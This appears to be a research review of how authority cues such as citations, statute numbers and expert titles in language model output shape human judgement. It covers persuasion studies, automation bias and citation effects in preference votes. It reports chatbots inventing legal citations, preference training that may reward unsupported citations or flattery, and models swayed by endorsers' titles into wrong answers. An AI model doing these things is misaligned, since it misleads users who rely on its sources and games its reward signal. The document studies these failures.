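# Authority and legitimacy cues in language model output and their effect on human judgement

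## Why people rely on authority and legitimacy cues

An authority cue is a sign that a claim comes from an expert or a respected source, such as a citation, a credential or a named institution. A legitimacy cue is a sign that a claim or request has official or legal standing, such as a statute number, legal wording or an agency's name. People use both every day to decide what to believe, because nobody has the time or training to check everything. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing in which these cues are common, and they produce the same cues in their answers. Researchers in psychology, computer science, medicine and law study how the cues affect a model's answers, and how those answers affect the judgement of people who rely on them.

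Some cues are unbacked, meaning that nothing supports the authority they imply. A chatbot may cite a court case that does not exist, or a real article that does not contain the claim. Some lawyers have filed citations to nonexistent cases and only learned of the error afterward. Readers who do not check the source cannot tell an unbacked cue from a good one.

### From the source to the reader

Suppose that a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting, and the tenant asks a chatbot whether this is legal. The chatbot searches the web and finds two pages. A property management company has written that landlords may deduct the cost of repainting under section 48 of the Tenancy Act, a fictional law. A volunteer at an advice charity has written, in plain words and without a citation, that landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear. The volunteer is right, and section 48 deals with something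 else. The chatbot repeats the company's answer, and the tenant gives up her claim.

A model may *inherit* the human habit of giving weight to a cue, and so favour the page with the statute number. It can also *introduce* a cue that the source lacked. If the company's page had contained no statute number and the chatbot had added one, the tenant would have seen a legal basis that nobody had asserted. A model can also *pass on* the effect of a cue, when a cue in the source changes the model's answer and so the reader's decision. If the chatbot leaves out the statute number and tells the tenant only that the deduction is lawful, she sees no cue to question, even though one determined the answer.

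These three routes call for different evidence. Researchers can test whether a model inherits the habit by adding or removing a cue, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and comparing the change in the model's answers with the change in people's. They can test whether it introduces cues by comparing its answers with its sources. Showing that it passes cues on is hardest, because researchers have to trace a cue from the source to a person's decision. The decision matters because a model that favours statute numbers does little harm to a tenant who calls a lawyer anyway.

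### Two ways of judging a message

Long before language models existed, social psychologists worked out why a statute number might sway the tenant. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes two ways people judge whether a message is right. In systematic processing, they examine its content and evidence. In heuristic processing, they apply a quick rule, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to notice, such as the speaker's job title. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a similar theory, the elaboration likelihood model, at about the same time. They call careful thought about the arguments the central route to persuasion, and reliance on simple cues the peripheral route.

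In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) argue that confidence largely determines which of the two modes people use. People prefer to spend little effort, but they also want to be reasonably sure of their judgement. The level of confidence they want is their "sufficiency threshold". They try the quick rule first and stop there if it makes them confident enough. If a gap remains, they examine the content, provided that they are able to. The gap widens when the judgement has personal consequences, because people want more confidence, or when they have a reason for doubt, because they feel less confident. People who lack the time or knowledge to examine the content carefully cannot close the gap that way.

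A citation can add weight to a claim and also make the reader confident enough to stop looking into it. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) reviews work in which people read a message more carefully when they had reason to doubt the source's trustworthiness than when the source was clearly trustworthy.

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports a classic test of an authority cue. The researchers played 145 University of Missouri students a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some students heard strong arguments, with statistics and data, and others heard weak ones that relied on quotations and personal opinion. The researchers attributed the recording either to a commission led by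 a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. They also told half the students that the university might introduce the exam the following year, and the other half that any change was ten years away. The table gives each group's average attitude towards the exam on a standardised scale, with higher scores being more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
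|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The expert source had most of its effect on students who had little reason to think about the arguments. Among students whom the exam would never affect, it raised the average by about 0.7 points, while strong arguments raised it by about 0.3 over weak ones. Among students who might have to sit the exam, the expert source added only about 0.1 points and strong arguments added about 1.1.

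In the same experiment, the researchers also asked students to rate how qualified the speaker was, from 1 to 11. Attributing the message to the commission instead of the high school class raised the rating from 5.7 to 6.8. Using strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. The students inferred expertise more from the quality of the argument than from the named source, which suggests that a chatbot with a well-organised answer could seem like an expert even if it cites no one.

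High stakes do not always protect people from relying on cues. The Missouri students could judge the arguments because the subject was university exams. The tenant has every reason to think hard about her deposit, but motivation will not give her the knowledge to read a housing statute. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list little knowledge of the topic and time pressure among the conditions in which cues alone tend to guide judgement. Many people consult a chatbot because they lack knowledge or time.

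Cues can influence even careful readers. In a 1994 experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe, participants read about a new telephone answering machine in a text attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or to a Kmart sales pamphlet. Participants who thought their opinion hardly mattered went by the source and ignored the arguments. Those who thought it mattered examined the arguments, and relied on them when they clearly contradicted the impression the source gave. But when the arguments were a mixture of strong and weak, these careful readers interpreted the same text more favourably if they thought it came from the magazine. Evidence on real legal and medical questions is often mixed too, so a citation may influence readers' thinking even as they try to check it.

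Chaiken and Ledgerwood present this combination of the two modes as a difference from the elaboration likelihood model, which they say treats the two routes as mutually exclusive. For cues, the difference is small in practice, because Petty and Briñol also hold that a source's expertise can bias careful thought. They add that expertise can change how confident people are in their own thoughts about a message. If a weak message has prompted mostly unfavourable thoughts, learning afterwards that it came from a credible source can make people more sure of their objections, and so less persuaded.

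People also choose their rules to suit themselves. Someone with a position to defend may apply "experts know best" when the expert agrees, but find a reason to distrust an expert who disagrees. The landlord in the example would presumably find section 48 more convincing than the tenant would.

### When the shortcut is reasonable

Trusting cues can be reasonable. Chaiken and Ledgerwood point out that people can learn to associate experts with correctness because experts do tend to be correct. How much weight a cue deserves depends on how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the exact weight.

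Take 200 claims, of which 100 are true and 100 false, so that a reader who knows nothing else should give each an even chance. Suppose that authors attach a citation to 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. (The numbers are illustrative.) The reader will then meet 120 claims with citations, of which 80 are true. Written as a formula:

P(true | citation) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.67

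A reader who sees a citation is therefore justified in raising their belief in the claim from 50% to 67% without looking anything up. Of the 80 claims without a citation, only 20 are true, so a reader who sees no citation should lower their belief to 25%.

Now suppose a language model writes the claims and attaches a citation to 80 of the 100 true ones and 80 of the 100 false ones. Half of the 160 cited claims are true, and so are half of the uncited ones, so a citation carries no information about whether a claim is true. But a reader who formed the habit on human writing will still give each cited claim a 67% chance of being true and will still doubt the uncited ones. The reader reasons as before and cannot see from any single answer that the relation between citations and truth has changed.

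The harm done by the old habit of trusting a claim more because it has a citation depends on how accurate the model is. If 90% of the model's claims are true, and it cites true and false claims equally often, readers should be 90% confident in a cited claim, and the habit raises their confidence only to about 95%. The distortion is larger on questions where the model is right about half the time, which are also the questions on which readers most need a reliable signal. Even then, a citation may help a reader who opens it. If the sources for the true claims exist and support them, and the sources for the false claims do not, checking the sources would perfectly separate the true claims from the false ones.

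Chaiken noted in 1980 that people who rely too heavily on simple rules will sometimes accept or reject conclusions that they would have judged differently on a closer look. Language models give people more opportunities for both errors, because adding a citation takes a model almost none of the work it used to take an author.

### Deference to the machine

Besides trusting the statute, the tenant may trust the chatbot itself, whatever it cites. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied this tendency for decades. They call it automation bias, which means following an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, quotes in full a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as "a heuristic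 replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two kinds of error. A person commits an error of omission by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and an error of commission by following a wrong instruction from the aid.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates worked through simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and reported their position on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka told this group that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the aid was not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

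Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the students who worked alone. Automation bias is hard to deal with because the aid prevented more errors than it caused, and a person who stopped using it would do worse.

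The students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors. In a further experiment, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling participants to verify the aid's output, and showing a "Verify" prompt on the screen each made no difference to either kind of error. When she explained to participants that people tend to make these errors, they followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

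People rely on authority cues in large part because other tasks compete for their attention. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency, or insufficient monitoring of an automated system, arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on decision aids, mostly clinical ones, in 2012. Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites their review for the conclusion that relying too much on such aids can lead people to adopt incorrect judgements.

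These older systems differ from chatbots in ways that probably matter. Okumura says that language models give fluent explanations with their advice, which make it seem more credible, and that they write in the same assured voice on every subject, so users without specialist knowledge have little to help them tell good advice from bad. This is plausible but not yet established. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, notes that the added effect of fluent language remains untested. Chatbot output can also be harder to check. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, and often did not, whereas checking a legal citation means finding, reading and understanding the statute.

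Automation bias and trust in authority are easy to confuse when a chatbot cites its sources, because the reader encounters a machine and a cited authority at once. In other settings, one can occur without the other. Software that claims to detect AI-written essays may give a teacher a figure such as "AI content: 87%". *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* treats that number as a cue that seems precise and technologically authoritative, although it comes with no named expert or institution. A teacher who accepts the figure defers to the machine, while someone who accepts a claim because a friend attributes it to the Supreme Court defers to the source. Researchers can separate the two in an experiment by varying whether a person or a machine delivers a claim from the same named source, and then varying the source while keeping the messenger the same.

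The two kinds of deference can also add up. Suppose the tenant starts at even odds and takes the chatbot's answer as evidence that doubles the odds, which brings her to two to one, or 67%. If she then treats the statute number as separate evidence that doubles them again, she reaches four to one, or 80%. But if the chatbot would have supplied a statute number whether or not its answer was true, she has counted the same evidence twice and should have stopped at 67%.

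The practical remedy for both kinds of deference is to check the output. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools for screening job applicants, drew on the elaboration likelihood model and research on automation bias. It found that how intensively people verified the tool's output affected the quality of their decisions.

### Measuring good and bad reliance

Counting how often people follow an aid reveals little if following it is usually right and sometimes wrong. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring adoption of correct advice and resistance to incorrect advice separately. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Adoption of correct advice is the rate at which people switched to the AI's answer when they were first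 wrong and the AI was right. Resistance to incorrect advice is the rate at which people kept their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a person judges 100 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 40 cases, the person is wrong at first and the AI is right. The person switches in 30 of these, so adoption of correct advice is 75%. In another 20 cases, the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. The person holds firm in 8 of these, so resistance to incorrect advice is 40%. Neither measure includes the remaining 40 cases, in which the two agree from the start, correctly in 30 and wrongly in 10, and the person changes nothing. The person's total rises from 50 correct answers alone to 68 with the AI, but this improvement doesn't show that the person gave up 12 answers that were right.

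Now suppose that adding citations to everything the AI produces makes the person more willing to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. Adoption rises to 36 out of 40, and resistance falls to 4 out of 20. The total rises only from 68 to 70, which is what the AI would have scored by itself, so the person's judgement adds nothing to the score. A citation that helped people tell good advice from bad would raise adoption without lowering resistance, or raise both.

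At least one experiment with physicians has used these measures, but they do not fit every situation. They require a first answer, which many people who turn to a chatbot, including the tenant, do not have. They also leave out errors of omission, where the aid gives no advice to resist. And they show that a person switched answers, but not whether the machine, the citation or the argument was the reason. Researchers have to vary the cue and hold the advice constant to identify the reason.

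### How a model could acquire the habit

People relied on authority cues long before language models existed, but a model's use of them depends on how developers train it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and so picks up patterns in how people write, including where they put citations and what kinds of claims they attach them to. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, credit it with a growing share of recent gains in capability. In preference training, a common form of post-training, judges choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The judge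 may be a person or another language model, called an LLM judge, which researchers also use to grade finished models. Human habits can influence the model at each step. Okumura gives flattery as an example, explaining that users tend to rate answers that match their expectations above more accurate ones, and that training on those ratings may then make models more agreeable. If judges also favour answers with citations, whether or not the citations support the claims, the same process could teach a model to supply them.

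## What training and preference records suggest

Training could teach a model to rely on authority cues in two steps, starting with pretraining. Writers tend to cite sources for claims they accept, and editors and reviewers often reject claims that lack support. Writers also usually treat whatever follows "the Supreme Court held that" as settled for the rest of a document. A model that learns to predict such text could therefore learn to give more weight to cited claims. But the text mostly reflects what people accepted, which is only a rough guide to what was true.

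In the second step, preference training, judges who do not check citations may favour good and bad ones alike. Training can then reward the model for unsupported citations.

The first step is hard to test directly, because researchers would have to change the citations in a vast collection of text and retrain the model. Anyone can analyse records of the second, because several groups have published the votes of people who compared pairs of answers.

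### How votes become rewards

Researchers usually analyse preference data with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time.

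A reward model scores each answer from the text of the question and the answer. Its developers adjust it until its scores make the judges' recorded votes as probable as possible. They don't give it the judges' reasons for preferring an answer, so it can learn to use any feature of the text that is correlated with winning.

As an illustration, suppose that judges compare pairs of answers that are identical except that one has a citation. Nine judges in ten never check the citation and choose the cited answer 60% of the time. The tenth always checks, and chooses the cited answer 90% of the time if the source supports the claim and 10% of the time if it does not. The cited answer will then win 63% of votes when the source supports the claim and 55% when it does not. A supported citation therefore adds ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53 points to an answer's Bradley-Terry score, and an unsupported one adds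 ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

A reward model given only the text may be unable to distinguish backed citations from unbacked ones. If 80% of the citations in the data are backed, cited answers win 61.4% of votes overall, and the reward model learns to add 0.46 points for any citation. For an unbacked citation, that is more than twice what the judges' votes on such citations would justify.

More checking by the judges would not solve this problem on its own. If two judges in ten checked, unbacked citations would win only half the votes and should get no bonus. But backed citations would win more often, and because most citations in the example are backed, the bonus for any citation would rise to 0.52. The reward model also needs a way to tell backed citations from unbacked ones, such as access to the sources.

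Judges are known to favour length, another surface feature. Researchers can measure a preference for a surface feature by adding it to the formula. The gap in scores becomes (s_A − s_B) + γz, where s is now the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, z is the difference between the two answers on the feature, and γ is the feature's coefficient. If γ is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the strength of their models.

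LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for headings, bold text and lists were each about 0.03 or less. Adjusting for all four moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LLM judges can also favour longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this in an automatic benchmark, raising the correlation of its results with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Some longer answers are better, as LMSYS acknowledges, so the votes cannot show how much of the preference for length is a mistake.

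### Votes from the public

Citations allow a sharper test than length because researchers can check whether a source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this check using votes from a section of the Chatbot Arena website. Between March and May 2025, visitors could put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and vote for the answer they preferred. The researchers published 12,652 votes on 13 models. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209), as did longer answers (coefficient 0.334).

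The researchers then retrieved the web pages that the chatbots had cited in about 780 of the conversations. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it, and human experts checked some of the labels. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

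Miroyan and colleagues followed the LMSYS method, which divides the difference between the two answers' citation counts by their sum. An answer with six citations against four gets (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2, as does one with twelve against eight. The method then normalises the result again, in a step that the LMSYS post does not define, so one unit does not correspond to a fixed number of citations. By these coefficients, a one-unit advantage in supporting citations gives an otherwise equal answer a 1/(1 + e^−0.29) = 57.2% chance of winning, and a one-unit advantage in irrelevant citations gives it a 56.7% chance.

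The voters appear to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as good ones, and the reward-model argument depends on this pattern. Some of the bad citations would have been hard to spot without opening the page and reading it closely. When the researchers looked at examples, they found that models had cited loosely related pages or made claims that went slightly beyond the source.

The coefficient for contradicting citations was not significant, which may mean that voters neither rewarded nor punished them, or that the sample contained too few of them to detect an effect.

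After adjusting for the number of citations, the researchers found that answers citing technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better with voters than others, while those citing Wikipedia did slightly worse, so voters did not simply prefer the most prestigious sources. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date when someone asks about recent news. The number of citations mattered most on requests for analysis and made no significant difference on requests for practical guidance, such as help with fixing a fault. This may be because people can try out a fix but have no quick way to test an analysis.

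Citation format may have a small effect. Arena, the organisation behind the website, compared answers that kept the chatbot's original citation format with answers that used a standard one. The standard format had a coefficient of 0.044, which was statistically significant but did not noticeably change the rankings.

These results are all correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues emphasise. Each chatbot ran its own searches, so one that searched more thoroughly could have produced both more citations and a better answer. One model took part in two versions that used different amounts of search material. The version with more material cited more sources and won 63.9% of its comparisons on average, against 57.6% for the other. The votes cannot show whether people preferred the extra citations or the extra information.

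### Votes from researchers

Scientists voting on questions in their own fields were less easily impressed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar website, *SciArena*, for questions about scientific literature. They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour's training. The website gave both models the same 30 passages from papers and showed their answers in plain text with uniform citations, which removed some of the differences in searching and layout that complicate *Search Arena*.

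In a sample of 3,000 votes, the coefficient was 0.155 for citations that supported the claim, −0.154 for citations that were irrelevant or contradicted it, and only 0.039 for the total number of citations. If the units are comparable to those in *Search Arena*, an answer with one more unit of supporting citations than its rival has a 53.9% chance of winning, and an answer with one more unit of irrelevant or contradicting citations has a 46.2% chance. A reward model trained on these votes would be much less likely to reward citations that don't support the claim, provided that it could detect them.

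The contrast with the public is probably real, but the two studies measured slightly different things. Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so the contradicting ones may account for part of the negative effect. They also used a different language model, o4-mini, to label the citations.

Expertise does not always have this effect. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes another voting site, ScienceArena, where PhD students and faculty members compared AI-written research material. For literature reviews, voters consistently preferred answers with more citations, even when the text discussed each source only briefly. Answers that explained fewer but more important works in greater depth often lost. The paper calls a large number of citation markers a visual sign of academic authority. It gives examples but no coefficients, so the size of the effect is unknown,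 and longer answers may have had more citations. Literature reviews are also supposed to cover many sources, so it is more reasonable to consider the number of citations there than in an answer to the tenant's question about her deposit.

The most detailed analysis of researchers' votes found that extra citations counted against an answer. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, took 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* and 169 from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions on which 31 annotators with PhD-level training had compared answers. They separated the number of citations from the diversity of the sources, which they measured with a formula called Shannon entropy:

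Diversity = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with four citations has a diversity of 0 if they all go to one source and 2 if each goes to a different source.

In the *SciArena* votes, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects in ResearchQA were larger, at +11.7 and −6.5 points, but much less precise because the sample was small. ResearchQA's annotators also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation.

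The negative effect may have arisen because researchers disliked repeated citations, or the clutter they add to the text, rather than long reference lists. Because the analysis holds diversity constant, an answer with more citations than its rival will often cite the same sources repeatedly. For example, eight citations spread evenly over four sources have the same diversity, 2, as one citation to each.

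### Why the votes disagree

Zhao and colleagues found a slight preference for more citations, and Hou and colleagues found the opposite. Both used votes from the same website, so the disagreement probably comes from their statistical controls rather than from differences between voters. Hou and colleagues adjusted for diversity, length and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, and allowed the effects to vary between models and subjects. Without the adjustment for diversity, the effect of citation count partly reflects the number of different sources, which the researchers who voted liked. The positive effect in *Search Arena* may also include a preference for a wider range of sources.

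Controls are a less convincing explanation for why the public rewarded irrelevant citations while researchers penalised bad ones. The two groups differed in what they knew. Anyone could vote in *Search Arena*, where the most common topics were comparisons of technology, market analysis and fictional characters. The researchers in *SciArena* worked in the fields they were judging, so they might recognise a paper and know it did not contain the claim. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's account of heuristic processing would predict this difference, since people who know little about a topic have less besides the cues to judge by.

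Access to sources may matter too. Hou and colleagues report that the annotators in both of their datasets could open the cited papers, but none of the three analyses accounts for whether a voter opened a source before voting. The analyses therefore can't separate the effect of what voters already knew from the effect of checking sources. Researchers could separate the two by hiding the links from a random half of the experts and seeing whether those experts still marked down bad citations.

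A vote shows only which answer someone preferred. A person may prefer an answer with many citations because it offers more to read, without believing it more than the other. Experiments can test this directly by asking readers how much they trust an answer.

### Language models as judges

Developers often use LLM judges because experts are slow and expensive. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four open models and asked each to choose the better one, considering relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, and Skywork is a reward model. None could open the sources. The table shows how an increase of one standard deviation in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning on the *SciArena* questions, in percentage points. Effects marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

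| Judge | More diverse sources | More citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

All four models favoured diverse sources about three or four times as strongly as the researchers did, although the models could not check whether those sources supported the claims. A language model trained on these models' choices could score higher by spreading its citations over more sources, whether or not it had used them.

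The results for the number of citations do not fit a simple version of the reward-model argument, because reward models evidently do not always favour answers with more citations. Only Llama and Skywork had a significant preference, and both preferred fewer. Skywork, the only trained reward model, penalised extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did. What reward models favour is likely to depend on the data and methods used to build them.

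On ResearchQA, none of the models significantly penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, a fault that people noticed and that can be found without opening any source. Only Llama and Gemma significantly preferred diverse sources there, by 7.8 and 8.8 points.

To go beyond correlations, Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the answers unchanged. They changed the publication years to incorrect past years or to future years, shuffled the words in each title, or swapped the web addresses between references. Wrong years and scrambled titles lowered the models' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapped addresses, which would send a reader to the wrong paper, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the change was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

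The models respond to the details of a reference list, but the experiment does not show that they were detecting errors. A year in the future is an obvious mistake, yet all four models penalised it less than a wrong year in the past. They may have learned the correct dates of some papers in training, or they may have scored certain years higher for some other reason. In either case, an invented reference with a believable title and date would contain none of the faults that the researchers introduced.

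LLM judges also disagree with experts about which answer is better overall. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of models on 2,000 of their researchers' votes. The best, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researcher 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate check, a second researcher agreed with the first 82% of the time. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may do better. But a developer who replaces experts with an LLM judge will train on different preferences, and the judge's errors may be harder to predict.

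### From preferences to behaviour

Preference records show what judges chose, but not what a language model would learn from those choices. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could use their votes to train reward models, but they did not train a language model on the votes to see whether its citations changed, and neither did Zhao and colleagues or Hou and colleagues. The second step of the argument therefore rests on evidence about the judges and on how reward models work in general.

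The evidence from the votes is correlational, but this weakens the argument less than it might seem. Hou and colleagues point out that a feature does not have to cause a preference for an LLM judge to learn to rely on it. Suppose voters care only about thoroughness, and thorough answers happen to contain more citations. A reward model may learn to score citations highly because they are easier to detect than thoroughness. The language model can then raise its score by adding citations without making the answer more thorough.

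Researchers could test the argument by training two copies of the same language model. One would learn from ordinary votes. The other would learn from judges who had checked every citation, with a reward model that could also read the sources. If the first copy produced more citations that didn't support its claims, the votes would be the likely cause. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that developers collecting preference data give LLM judges tools for opening the cited documents, and give both human and LLM judges clearer instructions for assessing citations.

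### Other explanations for following cues

Suppose researchers show a model the property company's claim about repainting, with and without the reference to section 48, and the model accepts the claim more often with the reference. The model might have copied a human bias, but there are at least three other explanations, and they predict different results in further tests.

The model may have learned which sources tend to be reliable. Claims with statute numbers may well have been right more often than other claims in its training data, in which case giving them more weight is reasonable. A model that works this way should give more weight to a housing tribunal than to a celebrity chef on a question about deposits. It should also rely less on the cue when there is other good evidence about the answer, or when the prompt includes a warning that the source is often wrong. An invented statute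 number could still mislead such a model because it looks like a real one.

The model may also be agreeing with the user. Preference training can encourage flattery, as Okumura explains, and a user who quotes a statute seems to believe the claim. If this is the reason, the user's opinion should matter more than the cue. The model should more often accept that the landlord has a right to deduct when the user says she believes it than when the same claim, with the same statute number, appears on a web page she has no opinion about.

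If the model has copied a human bias, it should be swayed by the same cues as people are, and to a similar degree, even where the cue is no evidence of who is right, such as a professor's title on a question outside the professor's field. If the bias came from preference training, it should be stronger after that training than before. A study at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which tested people and models on the same source labels, warns that alignment training may spread human shortcuts in this way.

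An authority cue might change a model's answer only because it adds text to the prompt, since adding any sentence can change an answer. If that is the whole explanation, a sentence of the same length about the weather should change answers just as often, and the changes the cue causes should not favour the claim it supports. Experiments on authority cues therefore need a comparison with neutral text.

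More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model. Learned reliability and copied bias are especially hard to separate, because people's habits partly reflect which sources have been right in the past. The most useful tests use cues that impress people but are known to be poor guides to the truth.

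## Controlled tests of whether models defer to authority

In 2024, language models seemed to give authority cues too little weight. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which answer it gave.

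The researchers then used another model to edit the passages. Passages with added scientific references won no more often, and sometimes less often, than passages with "Thanks for reading!" added at the end. Adding an opening line stating that the passage was about the question made it win much more often. The five models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, relied mostly on how relevant a passage looked.

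Later experiments have found large effects from authority cues, but both the models and the tests have changed since 2024. Wan and colleagues added references to passages of about 365 words, where the rest of the text could also influence the model. Most later experiments put the cue in a single line that names an answer and who supports it.

### Endorsements from students and experts

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions from four datasets, one of algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), one of law exams (LEXam) and two of medical exams (MedMCQA and MedQA). After each question, they added one line in the form "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]". The medical personas were a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident and a board-certified physician. The algebra personas ranged from a high-school student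 to a professor, and the legal ones from an undergraduate to a senior legal counsel. Each persona endorsed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another. The line gave no reasons, so only the title changed from one rank to the next.

The clearest case is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It answered 54.3% of the MedQA questions correctly without an endorsement. The table shows its accuracy with each endorsement.

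| Who endorsed an answer | Accuracy when the endorsement was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's endorsement of an answer raised the model's accuracy by 38.1 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 35.6 points when the answer was wrong. A first-year student's endorsement lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points when the answer was wrong, but by 12.7 points when it was right, according to the paper's table. The paper's text describes this second effect as near zero. The model may have treated a beginner's support for an answer as evidence against it.

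Any added line can change a model's answers, so comparing endorsers of different ranks is a safer test of authority than comparing an endorsed question with the plain one. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose from 52.3% on the plain question to 70.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The model may have ruled out the student's choice, or the extra line may have changed how it handled the question. When a physician endorsed the wrong answer, accuracy was 46.0%. The student and physician prompts differed only in the title, so the title accounts for the 24-point gap between them.

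Mammen and colleagues also measured how certain the models were, using the entropy of the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it divides the probability evenly. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the distilled DeepSeek model's average entropy fell by 0.261, although 81% of its answers were wrong. A system that sends only uncertain answers to a person for review would therefore miss more of the errors. Some models reacted differently; Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for example, became less certain when a professor endorsed a wrong answer to an algebra problem.

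The paper's method cannot support its conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. The researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities of the answer letters, so the reasoning models could not write out intermediate steps first, as they normally do. The largest model in the experiment had 32 billion parameters, so the results may also not apply to the leading commercial models.

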